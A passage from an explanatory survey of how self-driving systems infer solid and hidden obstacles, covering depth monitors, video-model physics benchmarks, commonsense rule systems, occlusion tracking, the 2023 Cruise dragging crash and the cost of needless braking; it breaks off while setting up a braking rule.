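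A network given a single image can only infer distance from visual cues, such as how large a car looks or how far below the horizon an object meets the road. How it interprets those cues depends on its training.

Suppose a wall across the lane is painted with an exact picture of the road behind it. If the wall is 40 metres away, a lidar pulse returns after 267 billionths of a second, as it would from any other wall at that distance. Every painted point shifts by 7.5 pixels between the two cameras' images, including the painted horizon, which would hardly shift on a real road. But a single image taken from the viewpoint the picture was painted for is identical to an image of the open road. No program can detect the wall from that image alone, whether it learned about solid bodies in training or was given explicit rules.

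A moving camera provides more evidence. As the car approaches the wall, the whole picture on it grows at the same rate, whereas on a real road the nearby tarmac rushes past and the horizon stays still. Networks that process frames from several moments, as Tesla's does, receive this information, but their training may or may not have taught them to use it.

Motion is also a slow way to measure distance straight ahead. If a crate is 40 metres away and its edge is half a metre to one side of the camera's path, the edge moves by only about 0.7 pixels in the image after the car has driven 2 metres. After 10 metres it has moved by about 4 pixels, which is enough for a rough estimate, but at 20 metres a second driving that far takes half a second and covers a quarter of the distance to the crate.

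Measured distances still need interpretation. Lidar can miss dark surfaces, glass and thin objects such as chains, and Shi and colleagues note that strong reflections can produce ghost points and swollen outlines. A learned network can clean up these errors, but in deleting phantom obstacles it may also delete a real one of a kind it was not trained on, which reintroduces the original problem.

Schmarje and colleagues used distances measured with a pair of cameras to check the boxes their learned detector had already proposed. Distance changes steadily from the bottom of a box to the top if the box covers flat road, but hardly changes if it covers an upright object. Rejecting the boxes that covered flat road removed drawings and shadows. This cut the rate of false detections by about a quarter on both datasets with paired images, and the detector found as many unfamiliar objects as before.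 But the check can only remove boxes, so it can't help if the detector proposes none for the painted wall.

### FuzzRisk: braking when two channels disagree

*FuzzRisk* (Liao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) uses depth to find objects that a detector has missed. Its monitor runs alongside an ordinary camera-based detector and slows the car when their outputs differ too much.

The monitor starts with a map of the estimated distance at every pixel. It takes the inverse of each distance, so that a one-metre step in depth at 5 metres counts about 14 times as much as the same step at 20 metres. It then subtracts the average map from its training scenes, which removes the road that is always in front of the car and leaves mostly nearby objects. A standard edge-finding program outlines these objects, and the monitor draws a box around each outline without giving it a category.

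Next, the monitor pairs its boxes with the detector's boxes and calculates how much each pair overlaps and how much their distances differ. If an object is 10 metres away according to the depth map and 15 according to the detector, the discrepancy is 5/10, or 0.5. An unpaired object gets the worst possible values. A set of fuzzy rules, which use degrees such as "fairly high" instead of a strict yes or no, converts the averages into a risk between 0 and 1. The car starts to slow down when the risk exceeds 0.5.

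Liao and colleagues tested the monitor on 110 busy scenes from nuScenes. In the scenes with rare objects, chosen using annotations by Li and colleagues, the depth channel found just over 40% of the objects that the detector had missed. Elsewhere in the tests, the detector kept missing a person in a wheelchair, and the monitor indicated a high risk. They also simulated a car park with a cow, an animal absent from the detector's training. The car slowed down in time with the monitor, but would have hit the cow without it. Across their simulations, the monitor avoided more than 80% of collisions. They give no matching figure for how often it slowed the car unnecessarily.

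FuzzRisk takes its distances from ZoeDepth, a learned network that infers depth from a single image, so both channels depend on training and on the same camera. That matters because a second channel helps most when its mistakes are independent of the first channel's. If one channel misses 10% of obstacles and the other misses 20%, and their mistakes are independent, 2% of obstacles are missed by both. That share can rise to 10% if the same obstacles are hard for both channels.

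The results show some of this overlap. In ordinary scenes, the depth channel found 75% of the objects the detector had found, but only 30% of those the detector had missed. At night it did badly on both, finding 19% and 30% respectively. Liao and colleagues chose a single-camera method partly to keep the cost down. Giving the same monitor lidar distances instead would make the two channels more independent, and would also help at night because lidar emits its own light.

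## Do models trained on video learn that bodies are solid?

An occupancy network learns which cells are filled, but engineers still supply the rule against driving through them. Some researchers expect networks to learn that rule too. A network trained to predict how videos continue will process many clips of balls bouncing off walls and cups resting on tables, and its predictions should improve if it treats bodies as solid. Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, concluded that a general learning method can pick up intuitive physics without having it built in. Their results support this much better for some physical principles than for solidity.

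### Measuring a network's surprise

The test adapts the violation-of-expectation experiments on infants. Researchers prepare two videos that differ in a single event, such as a ball that bounces off a brick in one and passes through it in the other. The network receives the opening frames of each video and predicts the rest. Researchers call the distance between the prediction and the actual video "surprise". A pair counts as correct if surprise is larger for the impossible video, so guessing would get 50% right.

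Garrido and colleagues, who work at Meta, tested a network called V-JEPA, which does not predict pixels. An encoder converts each small patch of video into a list of numbers. During training, the program hides large blocks of a three-second clip, and a second network, the predictor, has to supply the lists for the hidden blocks. The encoder trains alongside the predictor, so the lists can leave out details that are impossible to predict, such as the flicker of individual leaves. In the test, the hidden part is simply the future:

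surprise = average of |predicted number − actual number|

Nobody trained V-JEPA on impossible events or told it which principle a video would test.

The differences in surprise between possible and impossible videos are small. For object permanence, the principle that objects don't vanish or appear from nowhere, average surprise was about 0.57 for impossible videos and 0.56 for possible ones, and it varied more than this between scenes. Comparing matched pairs cancels out the variation between scenes, but a car on the road has no matched video. Garrido and colleagues also scored videos one at a time, which is harder. When they used the peak surprise in each video instead of the average, the largest V-JEPA did slightly better than human volunteers.

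### V-JEPA's scores on solidity

Garrido and colleagues tested V-JEPA on three collections of paired videos. It got 98% of pairs right on IntPhys, which has simple computer-generated scenes, 66% on GRASP, which is also computer-generated, and 62% on InfLevel-lab, which uses real footage. IntPhys tests permanence, continuity and constancy of shape, but not solidity.

For each principle, the table gives the average over five training runs of a medium-sized V-JEPA and the average over 20 untrained networks with random weights.

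| Principle | Test | V-JEPA | Untrained networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanence | IntPhys | 85.7% | 51.4% |
| Continuity | IntPhys | 86.3% | 51.2% |
| Permanence | GRASP | 70.7% | 54.1% |
| Continuity | GRASP | 65.0% | 55.0% |
| Permanence | InfLevel-lab | 72.1% | 52.5% |
| Solidity | GRASP | No significant gain over untrained networks | – |
| Solidity | InfLevel-lab | No significant gain over untrained networks | – |

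The comparison included only five trained networks, so it could have missed a modest gain. InfLevel-lab is also a poor test of whether V-JEPA has learned solidity, because each trial depends on a hidden feature of one object that only an earlier clip shows, and V-JEPA processes only a few seconds of video at a time. When the team relabelled the videos so that the earlier clip no longer mattered, V-JEPA's scores rose, but so did those of the untrained networks. This suggests that the relabelled videos contained a visual cue to the right answer.

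Garrido and colleagues suggest that V-JEPA does badly on solidity and collisions because objects seldom interact in its training videos. They add that it may need a more powerful design, or that a learner may have to handle objects itself. V-JEPA learned permanence and continuity from surprisingly little data. A version trained on 128 hours of video still got more than 70% of pairs right on every principle in IntPhys. So the case against built-in knowledge is fairly good for permanence and continuity but unproven for solidity.

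A later result seems to contradict this. *Time-JEPA* (2026) reports that the original V-JEPA got 82.4% of GRASP's solidity pairs right, but only 56.5% of its permanence pairs. However, Garrido and colleagues warn that untrained networks can score highly on GRASP by picking up accidental differences between the videos, and *Time-JEPA* gives no untrained network's score for comparison. V-JEPA averaged 50.7% over all eight principles, so its average on the other six was about 44%, which is below chance. With an average that low, the network is probably responding to something other than physics, which could just as easily have raised its solidity score.

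### IntPhys 2

Bordes, Garrido and colleagues built *IntPhys 2* (2025), a harder test, because V-JEPA had nearly reached the top score on the old one. Its main set has 1,012 videos in realistic computer-generated settings, with shadows, textured objects and often a moving camera. Something blocks the view of the crucial object for part of each video, so the network has to retain information about it.

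Each scene comes in four versions. In one solidity scene, a silver ball rolls down a path with or without a brick on it, and either changes course or rolls straight on. The ball should change course if there is a brick to hit and roll straight on if there isn't, so the other two versions are impossible. If a network's surprise depends only on how the ball moves, it will be right about either the pair with the brick or the pair without it, but wrong about the other, and score 50%.

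The table shows accuracy with a fixed camera, then with a moving one. V-JEPA 2 is Meta's successor to V-JEPA, VideoMAEv2 predicts pixels, Cosmos is a video generator from Nvidia, and Gemini 2.5 Flash is a Google language model that accepts video.

| | Permanence | Continuity | Solidity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 100% / 99.3% | 99.0% / 94.4% | 96.2% / 95.2% |
| V-JEPA | 63.5% / 67.7% | 50.0% / 57.4% | 50.0% / 52.1% |
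| V-JEPA 2 | 59.6% / 57.4% | 57.7% / 75.0% | 46.2% / 58.5% |
| VideoMAEv2 | 63.5% / 50.0% | 65.4% / 54.4% | 48.1% / 59.6% |
| Cosmos | 51.9% / 41.2% | 53.9% / 50.0% | 48.1% / 55.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 64.4% / 58.8% | 54.8% / 55.2% | 55.8% / 56.4% |

No model did clearly better than guessing on solidity. The best score, 59.6%, is less impressive than it looks because Bordes and colleagues tried a range of settings for each model and report the best result for each column. The percentages also suggest that the test used only 94 moving-camera pairs, and guessing on that many pairs would typically give a score about five points above or below 50%. Humans had a harder task than the predictive networks because they judged videos one at a time, while the networks compared pairs.

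These models date from 2025 or earlier, and current language models that accept video may do better. Meta keeps the answers to another 344 videos private so that developers cannot train on them, and scores new entries on a public leaderboard.

In 2026, researchers have instead mostly tested whether the numbers inside a network contain information about what is possible, even if the network's surprise does not reflect it. They do this by training a small classifier on those numbers with labelled examples. In *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026) got 57.9% on IntPhys 2 this way with V-JEPA 2, against 50.0% for a classifier that used only simple statistics such as colour and frame-to-frame change. Both figures combine all four principles in the test.

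Other classifiers give very different results. In *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (2026), V-JEPA 2 scores 41.2%, 56.9% or 78.4% on IntPhys 2, depending on which of three types of classifier is applied to the numbers the model computes. The newer V-JEPA 2.1 scores at most 60.8%, below the 76.5% for VideoMAE, an older network that predicts pixels. All the scores are multiples of 1/51, so the test set was probably very small. They can't be compared with the scores in the table, because these classifiers were trained on labelled examples of impossible events.

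### A falling ball and a solid platform

Hristov and colleagues also ran a more direct test of solidity, closely resembling the shelf experiment with four-month-olds. In their computer-generated videos, a ball falls towards either a solid platform or a gap, then either stops at platform height or keeps falling. Stopping over the gap and falling through the platform are impossible, and the other two outcomes are normal. They varied the scene in 256 ways and measured V-JEPA 2's surprise.

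On average, surprise was higher when the ball stopped, whether or not there was a platform to stop it, probably because an abrupt stop is harder to predict than a continued fall. This gave the right answer over the gap but the wrong one on the platform, where a ball that passed through solid material caused less surprise than a ball that landed on it. The four-version design of IntPhys 2 reduces the score for this kind of response, which depends on the motion and not on whether it is physically possible, to 50%.

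The team then used surprise as an alarm, flagging a video as impossible when its surprise passed a threshold chosen on separate scenes. This classified 80.7% of the gap videos correctly but only 27.1% of the platform videos. It also flagged about 69% of all the normal videos as impossible, including every one in which the ball landed properly on the platform. A driving system with this alarm would constantly raise false alarms. The experiment covers one type of scene with limited colours and lighting, and Hristov and colleagues do not claim that it proves an absence of physical knowledge. But it shows that high surprise at an impossible event can have nothing to do with solidity.

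Surprise can also come from the wrong part of the video. Xu and Cai (2026), in *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, marked the patches of each video where the violation was visible, then compared surprise there with surprise over the whole predicted video. They used a V-JEPA model trained on footage from cameras worn by young children. Of 150 pairs, the model got 47 right by both measures, 24 only in the marked patches, 19 only over the whole video, and 60 by neither. In those 19 pairs, a conventional test would count the violation as detected, though the extra surprise came from elsewhere in the scene or from another moment.

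High scores for permanence and continuity hold up better under some of these checks. *Tracking Is Not Permanence* (2026) obtained 84.2% on the original IntPhys with one fixed setting, close to the 87.2% that Bordes and colleagues had reported for V-JEPA 2 as the best of several runs. *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (2026) found that information about whether an event is possible appears about a third of the way through such networks, with the same pattern for permanence, continuity and constancy of shape. In *LeWorldModel* (2026), surprise rose when objects jumped to a random place. This tests continuity but not solidity, because an object can pass through a wall while following a continuous path.

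### Video generators and physical law

Video generators provide a different kind of evidence, because anyone can watch their videos and see whether the bodies stay solid. Most current generators are diffusion models, which start with random noise and remove it in many small steps until a video remains.

In *How far is video generation from world model* (2024), Kang and colleagues tested whether video generators learn the laws of motion. They used videos from a simple two-dimensional simulator in which they controlled each object's size, mass and starting speed. According to the summary in *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (Esmati, Nath and colleagues, 2026), larger models still failed to extend basic mechanics beyond the range of their training data and instead imitated the nearest training example. For instance, a hypothetical generator trained on balls moving at 1 to 4 metres a second might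 start with one moving at 6 and draw it slowing to 4 for no physical reason. Esmati and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Huberman and colleagues that reports the same kind of failure, so the problem has persisted beyond the 2024 models.

Esmati and colleagues found that generators contain more physical information than their videos suggest. They took real and simulated test videos, ran each generator's process backwards from the finished video to noise, and recorded the numbers inside the network along the way. A simple classifier trained on those numbers could tell possible videos from impossible ones with 81.3% average accuracy on IntPhys and InfLevel, compared with 71.4% for a version of V-JEPA 2. The compressed video that goes into the generator gave only 50%, so the information must arise inside the network. The generators did not always use this information when making videos, much like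 the driving models that described a pedestrian and drove on.

These averages do not measure solidity separately. The classifier also learned from 60% of the videos in the same collections, so it may have learned cues specific to them. Motamed (2026), in *Do Generative Video Models Understand Physical Principles*, describes Physics-IQ, a test that makes such shortcuts harder. The generator has to continue the start of a video in unusual conditions, such as a rubber duck standing in the middle of a row of falling dominoes. In *WorldBench* (2026), results varied greatly between generated videos, so a generator may keep a wall solid in one video and let a ball through it in another.

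### An emerging concept or remembered cases

People who expect solidity to emerge with scale can point out that permanence and continuity have already emerged this way. No programmer gave V-JEPA a concept of an object, and larger versions generally did better than smaller ones. The largest V-JEPA that Garrido and colleagues tested has only about 650 million weights, far fewer than the biggest language models. On this view, solidity lags because it depends on contact between bodies, which is rarer in ordinary video, so more footage of contact should help.

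The opposing view is that the networks match new scenes to remembered ones and fail where nothing similar is stored. Kang's result directly supports this. Li, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *QuantiPhy*, similarly found that language models that accept video relied more on memorised facts than on the video when asked for numerical answers about motion. *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (2025) questions whether watching is enough. Xu and Cai report that a V-JEPA trained on recordings from three young children's head cameras had limited success on IntPhys 2.

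More data has not clearly helped with solidity. V-JEPA 2 was trained on roughly 22 million videos and images, compared with about 2 million videos for V-JEPA, but its solidity score on IntPhys 2 was slightly lower with a fixed camera and slightly higher with a moving one. Both differences could be due to chance. The two networks also differ in other ways, and neither dataset was chosen to show contact between objects, so this is weak evidence that scale in general doesn't help. It does count against the idea that more video of any kind will be enough.

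The two views make different predictions about new objects. If a network has learned solidity as a general principle, its surprise should rise when any body passes through any other, including pairs of shapes and materials absent from its training. If it relies on remembered cases, its performance should get worse as the objects become less familiar. Developers could test this by withholding some kinds of object from training and running the platform-and-gap experiment on those objects.

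### Generated driving scenes

The dispute matters in practice because developers use video generators to produce road scenes that nobody filmed. *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) lists several generative driving models, including GAIA-2, which produces matching views from several cameras according to the user's instructions, and OccWorld, which predicts how an occupancy grid will change. Waymo introduced its own generative model in 2026.

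Dangerous events make up a tiny share of recorded driving. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (Oh, 2026) points out that learning from real trials can be expensive, slow or unsafe. A developer could instead use a video generator to make a hundred videos of a sofa on a motorway at night and add them to the training data. For testing, the driving software can receive a generated image and choose how to steer and brake, and the generator then draws what the cameras would record next.

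If the sofa does not stay solid, the software may train on examples in which driving into it has no consequences, or pass a test despite failing to brake because the sofa fades away just before impact. Engineers can guard against this by keeping a separate record of the space the sofa fills and counting a collision whenever the car's outline overlaps that space, whatever the image shows. This works for objects the engineers placed, but not for ones the generator added, and it cannot correct how other generated vehicles move around the sofa.

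Ma and colleagues argue that a visually realistic model can still miss the evidence that should make a car change its action. They propose judging these models by whether they include rare developments that matter to a decision, but report no measurements of their own. The solidity tests described above used balls and other simple objects, so their scores may not apply to generators trained on roads. Theodoridis and colleagues included driving systems built from video generators in their tests, but they measured whether the planned path hit an obstacle, not whether the obstacle stayed solid in generated video.

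A direct test could borrow the design of the platform and the gap. The generator would continue two drives, one towards a crate and one towards a flat picture of a crate painted on the road, with the car holding its speed in both. The car should roll over the picture but never occupy the same space as the crate. Because results vary between runs, the test would need many videos of each scene and a program that estimates depth to check for overlap.

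Ordinary driving records are a poor source for learning this difference. Drivers nearly always brake or swerve before they reach a sofa, so a network can predict the footage correctly without learning whether the car could have gone through it. Ma and colleagues note that such records contain only the outcomes of actions that somebody took. Simulators and crash tests can supply some of the missing collisions. Without them, a request to show a car that does not brake for a sofa falls outside the training data, and a generator that imitates the nearest example may show a car driving along an open road.

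## Inferring an object that no sensor shows

When a car is following a lorry, the lorry can hide a broken-down van from the car's lidar and cameras. An occupancy network's output for the hidden cells is only a guess. A human driver may still infer that something is blocking the lane because the cars ahead all move over at the same place. Drivers also remember a cyclist who has just gone behind a bus, and they slow down at a blind corner even with no sign that anyone is there. Engineers can write rules for all of these inferences, but they have tested some much more than others.

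### Other drivers as evidence

*Commonsense Reasoning-Aided Autonomous Vehicle Systems* (Kimbrell, 2025) uses the behaviour of nearby vehicles to correct a driving system's vision, with rules written in Prolog, a programming language for deriving conclusions from stated facts. *Correcting Autonomous Driving Object Detection Misclassifications with Automated Commonsense Reasoning* (Kimbrell, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports more tests. Both papers use CARLA, a driving simulator whose records supply the correct answers.

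In plain words, the rule for obstacles is: if a group of vehicles changes lane in the same area, no junction is nearby, and the vision system has reported nothing in the way, then the vision system has missed an obstacle. Suppose the broken-down van is in the right-hand lane. The inference runs:

1. A neural network turns the images from six cameras into a map of the surroundings as they would look from above, 100 metres by 100 metres. The van is missing from the map.
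2. A second network classifies what each visible vehicle is doing. It labels two cars ahead "changing lane left".
3. A clustering program finds that both lane changes began close together within the same 20 seconds, and records them as a group action. Two vehicles are enough.
4. The rule finds no junction and no reported obstacle that would explain the group action, so the program adds an obstacle to the system's output.

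In effect, the program relies on other drivers' reasoning about solidity. They change lane because they can't drive through the van, and the program infers from their lane changes that the van is there. Similar rules correct misread traffic lights. If a stream of cars is crossing the junction in front of the car, the car's own light is almost certainly red, even if the vision system has classified it as green.

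Kimbrell and colleagues scored the system frame by frame, comparing the vision network alone (the baseline) with a hybrid in which the rules override the network wherever the two disagree. They also scored the rules alone, but only on eligible frames, which for traffic lights means frames with a junction and at least one group action nearby. The table gives the share of frames with the right answer.

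| Recording | Other vehicles | Baseline | Rules, eligible frames | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red light, Town 1 | 100 | 47.9% | 96.3% | 95.5% |
| Red light, Town 1 | 200 | 76.3% | 100% | 83.9% |
| Stopped vehicle, Town 3, first | About 20 | 49.4% | 100% | 100% |
| Stopped vehicle, Town 3, second | About 20 | 93.0% | 100% | 100% |
| Stopped vehicle, Town 3, third | About 20 | 39.2% | 100% | 100% |
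| Stopped vehicle, Town 3, lighter traffic | About 10 | 22.8% | 100% | 100% |

(The 2026 paper prints 85.5% for the first hybrid score, but its other figures for that recording imply 95.5%, which is what the 2025 paper gives.)

Neither paper states how many frames were eligible. For the first recording, the smallest numbers that reproduce all the published scores are 309 frames, of which 190 were eligible and 173 had a red light. The baseline found 25 of those red lights, and the hybrid found 172. That is a large improvement, although the baseline performed poorly partly because its training had not included rain. But all 173 red lights were in eligible frames, so a program that answered "red" in every eligible frame would have scored 91%, not far below the rules' score.

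The perfect scores for stopped vehicles are weaker evidence. Every frame in those recordings had an obstruction and a group lane change, so a program that always reported an obstacle would also have scored 100%. The test could not measure how often the rule reports an obstacle on a clear road. Kimbrell nevertheless concludes from two recordings of about 30 seconds each that the rules can always find an obstacle blocking a lane if there are vehicles nearby to observe.

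The traffic-light rules did less well in other towns. The hybrid always beat the baseline, but its accuracy ranged from 41% to 84%. In Town 4, with 100 vehicles, it found only 21% of the frames with a red light.

### When other drivers mislead the rule

The obstacle rule assumes that the drivers ahead can see something the car cannot, and that they changed lane because of it. But drivers also leave a lane together when it is about to end, when an exit is coming up, or to pass a slow tractor. The printed version of the rule allows for only one other explanation, a junction, so any of these could trigger it. Drivers also steer round potholes, which are not solid bodies, and round empty boxes that a car could safely hit.

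Blocked lanes are rare, which makes these mistakes more important. Suppose one stretch of road in 1,000 has a hidden obstacle, and two cars change lane at the same spot on 90% of the blocked stretches and 3% of the clear ones. Out of 100,000 stretches, the rule would infer an obstacle on 90 blocked ones and 2,997 clear ones, so only about 3% of its inferences would be right. A third car changing lane would strengthen the evidence, but not by much if its driver is simply following the other two. At these odds, the autonomous car should slow gently and look for more evidence rather than brake hard.

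The rule also needs traffic, so it can't help the first car that reaches an obstacle, or a car on an empty road, as in Tempe. One of the traffic-light rules infers a red light from a stationary vehicle at the front, but that vehicle may have broken down at a green light. Group behaviour also takes time to appear, so Kimbrell and colleagues left the first few frames after each change from red to green out of the rules' score. Programs drive the other vehicles in CARLA, and they probably behave more uniformly than people.

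### Consulting the rules only when the network is unsure

Checking rules on every frame takes computing time, so Kimbrell and colleagues also tried a version that consults them only when the vision network's uncertainty passes a threshold. They trained the network to output an amount of evidence for each category instead of a single probability. If there are *C* categories and the evidence adds up to *S*, then

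uncertainty from unfamiliarity = *C*/*S*.

With four categories, evidence of 97, 1, 1 and 1 adds up to 100 and gives an uncertainty of 0.04. Evidence of 2, 1, 1 and 1 adds up to 5 and gives 0.8, which suggests that the network has had little training on anything similar. Evidence of 49, 49, 1 and 1 also gives 0.04, even though it is split evenly between two familiar categories. The team measured this kind of doubt separately, using the probability of the leading category.

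They used that second measure for traffic lights, after adding noise to the light detector. Consulting the rules when a frame was uncertain raised accuracy from 61–79% to 83–96%, depending on the town. The threshold was a percentage of the average uncertainty over the whole recording. That average isn't available during a drive, so developers would have to set the threshold from earlier drives.

To test how the system handles unfamiliar objects, the team put animals on the road that were absent from the network's training. The baseline never reported one. With the uncertainty trigger, the system detected the animal in 29% of the frames that had one in front of the car in one town and 33% in another, with no false detections. These percentages match two in seven and one in three, so the number of frames may have been very small. Overall accuracy rose by only about two percentage points, because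 most frames had no animal and the baseline was already right about those.

Kimbrell and colleagues attribute the missed animals to the uncertainty estimate, which often stayed too low to activate the rules. The same problem could be worse for the van behind the lorry. The cameras record an ordinary lorry, so nothing in the image should raise the uncertainty estimate, and the rules may stay inactive where they could help most.

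### Explaining a disappearance

A hidden object is easier to infer if the system has already detected it. *Out of Sight But Not Out of Mind* (Suchan, Bhatt and Varadarajan, 2019) presents a tracker that uses abduction, or inference to the best explanation, when an object disappears. The same team's *Commonsense Visual Sensemaking for Autonomous Driving* (2020) gives a fuller account.

For each video frame, the tracker has a detector's boxes and a Kalman filter's predictions. A logic program then matches each track to a new box, pauses it, resumes it or ends it. Every pause needs an explanation, such as the object hiding behind another one or the detector missing it. The program can use "hides behind" only if the object's predicted box overlaps the other object's box and both objects were visible until then. Starting or ending a track carries a penalty, which favors explanations in which objects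 continue to exist.

In one of the team's examples, a car passes behind a bus. At frame 235 the detector finds the bus but not the car. The car's predicted box overlaps the bus, so the program pauses the car's track and records that the car is hidden behind the bus. At frame 268 a car appears, and the program resumes the old track instead of creating a new object. In another example, the program assumes that a hidden car is moving steadily and predicts when and where it will reappear. Another rule issues a warning if that place is in front of the autonomous vehicle.

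The team tested the tracker on KITTI's street scenes and on two sets of more general videos from the MOT Challenge. Tracking accuracy starts at 100% and falls with every missed object, false box and identity switch. The table compares the tracker with and without explanations.

| Test | Tracking accuracy | Identity switches | False boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI, cars | 45.7% → 50.5% | 1,097 → 165 | 785 → 1,311 |
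| KITTI, pedestrians | 28.7% → 32.6% | 539 → 115 | 1,261 → 1,899 |
| MOT 2017 | 41.4% → 46.2% | 779 → 800 | 4,877 → 5,195 |
| MOT 2020 | 49.5% → 50.7% | 36,560 → 17,658 | 5,271 → 4,120 |

On the street scenes, explanations cut identity switches by about 80%, so the program was much better at recognising that a reappearing car was the same one. False boxes rose by more than half, probably because the program sometimes keeps an object that has left the scene or misplaces one that is still hidden. The gain on MOT 2020 was small because, according to Suchan and colleagues, its cameras film crowds from slightly above, so few people are completely hidden.

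The program's speed limits its use in busy scenes. It processed about 34 frames a second on KITTI, but in an artificial test with heavily overlapping objects it slowed to 16 frames a second with 20 objects and took four seconds per frame with 100. Learned components can improve results more than the explanations do. In *ASP-Driven Visual Commonsense*, Suchan, Bhatt and Monsen report 62.0% on part of MOT 2017 for a later version that uses a neural network to compare objects' appearance and learns how to weight the evidence.

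None of these tests measured whether a car would brake in time for someone who was about to reappear. The tracker also depends on labels, because it matches a box to a track only if they have the same type. It could therefore lose track of a pedestrian in full view if her label kept changing, as Herzberg's did in Tempe.

### Planning for objects that may not exist

At a blind corner, the car has neither an earlier detection nor other drivers' behaviour from which to infer a hidden object. Mitsch and colleagues assign responsibility for a collision there to the hidden obstacle. *Planning for unknown objects by an autonomous vehicle* (Frazzoli and Qin, 2019), a patent belonging to the self-driving company nuTonomy, describes a more cautious system, which adds hypothetical objects to its model of the surroundings and plans around them as if they were real.

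The program starts by finding the boundary between the ground its sensors can observe and the ground hidden behind something. A stored map supplies the lanes in the hidden part, and the program marks a row of points along them. At each point it tries to place a shape the size of a vehicle. If the whole shape fits inside the hidden area, the program can treat it as a vehicle travelling along that lane at any speed up to a maximum, such as the speed limit. This test relies on the fact that objects take up space, so a hidden area two metres long can't conceal a car, though it can conceal a child.

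Suppose a wall hides a side street from which a hypothetical car could emerge at any moment. With a reaction time of half a second and braking at 6 metres per second squared, an autonomous vehicle 15 metres from the crossing point can stop before it from at most 39 km/h. At 5 metres the maximum is 19 km/h, so the vehicle must have slowed to that speed by then if the wall still hides the street. Once its sensors detect empty road in the side street, the hypothetical car cannot fit in the area that remains hidden, and the limit no longer applies.

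The patent also describes carrying the hidden area forward along the lane from one moment to the next. This is useful because cars move continuously. If a stretch of road was visibly empty one second before a bus blocked the view, and traffic there moves at no more than 14 metres a second, a car can have travelled at most 14 metres into it.

Choosing how many hidden objects to assume is difficult. A planner that assumed a pedestrian was behind every parked car would have to drive very slowly on most city streets. One of the patent's claims therefore covers generating objects "without saturating the non-observable part of the environment". The program can choose their type, size and speed based on what it has previously observed in the area. This keeps the guesses realistic but makes the program unlikely to plan for a kind of object that rarely appears there. The patent does not report how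 well these methods work on a road.

### The Cruise crash in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a Cruise taxi hit a pedestrian after another car threw her into the taxi's path, then dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres), according to the investigation report that Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator. Fortune (2024) reports that the taxi stopped after it detected her, then started to pull over with her pinned beneath it. She survived with severe injuries.

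The law firm Quinn Emanuel wrote the report, which is mainly about what Cruise told officials. The engineering consultancy Exponent analysed the technical causes in an 86-page document, which Cruise released in redacted form (Koopman, 2024). Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* lists three errors that led the car to drive on. The car failed to detect where the woman was, misidentified which part of it had hit her, and misjudged its own position. It was already in the lane next to the kerb, so it did not need to pull over into that lane.

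Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) adds that the software had accurately detected, classified and tracked the woman before the crash, although *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* says it lost track of her shortly before the impact. The software then classified the collision as a side impact, and its response to a side impact was to pull over.

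A system that expected bodies to go on existing could have reasoned as follows:

1. A person was in front of the car just before a collision.
2. People do not vanish.
3. The sensors do not find her in front of the car, beside it or behind it.
4. The space under the car is close to where she was last detected, and the sensors do not cover all of it.
5. She may therefore be under the car, and it must not move.

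Solidity reasoning would also have counted against the side-impact reading. If a person is directly in front of a car and the car drives forward, the front of the car hits the person. A side-impact reading therefore conflicts with the person's tracked position, which is a reason for the car to stay still until someone has resolved the conflict.

The methods described above would not have produced this argument without changes. In the program by Suchan and colleagues, an object can hide only behind another tracked object, and a car does not track itself, so the program would probably have inferred that the woman had left the field of view or that the detector had missed her. Frazzoli and Qin allow for hypothetical people in hidden areas, but the space under a car is nearly always hidden, and a system that always assumed someone was there could never drive off. The assumption is justified in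 this case because a tracked person disappeared at the moment of a collision.

Better use of the cameras might have been enough. Electrek's *Here's what happened at Cruise after the pedestrian dragging incident* (2024) reports that the woman's feet and lower legs were visible in the left-hand wide-angle camera from the impact until the final stop. The software briefly detected the legs but did not classify or track them. Exponent found no fault in the sensors, according to Fox Business. An expectation that she was still nearby could also have helped, because a faint detection of legs beside the wheel is much more credible if a person has just disappeared there.

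A stationary car blocks the lane, and other traffic may run into it. Software also loses track of people who have walked away, so a car that waited for every missing pedestrian would often be stuck. After a collision with a person, though, waiting several minutes for a remote operator to check the cameras is a minor drawback, and it would have kept the car from dragging the woman. To prevent the first impact, the software would have had to keep her in its model after losing track of her, and brake for her.

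## Solid but harmless objects, and the cost of braking for them

A robotaxi that waits for a remote operator after a collision loses a few minutes, but a car that brakes hard on a motorway because a plastic bag has blown into its lane may get hit from behind. The bag is solid, fills part of the lane and is in the car's path, so every step of the argument from solidity holds except the assumption that contact is worse than braking.

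Other needless stops come from errors at earlier steps in the argument. Steam and spray return laser echoes although no solid body is there. A steel plate covering a hole in the road is solid and gives a strong radar echo, but it lies flat enough to drive over. A guardrail on a bend is solid and heavy, but the car will turn before reaching it. Dead leaves, like the bag, are solid but harmless to hit. Braking for all of these would annoy passengers and endanger anyone following the car.

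### What a needless stop costs

Suppose a car travelling at 20 metres a second (72 km/h) brakes at 6 metres per second squared for a bag. Another car is following 20 metres behind at the same speed, and its driver takes 1.5 seconds to react, then brakes equally hard. By then, the first car is going 9 metres a second slower than the second. The gap keeps closing at that rate until the second car hits the first, about three seconds after the first car began braking, at a relative speed of 32 km/h. To avoid the crash, the second driver needed a gap of 30 metres, the distance the car covers during the reaction time.

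Rear-end crashes are common but seldom fatal. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) reports nearly 2.2 million police-reported rear-end crashes involving light vehicles in the United States in 2019, with 574,000 injuries and 1,798 deaths, or about one death for every 1,200 crashes. The agency does not estimate how many of these crashes followed unnecessary braking. Most of its argument concerns failures to brake when necessary, since it expects better automatic braking to save at least 362 lives a year.

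### When braking is worth it

A planner can weigh the two mistakes against each other. Let *p* be the probability that the object ahead is harmful to hit, *H* the harm of hitting it if so, and *B* the expected harm of braking. The car should brake when

*pH* > *B*.

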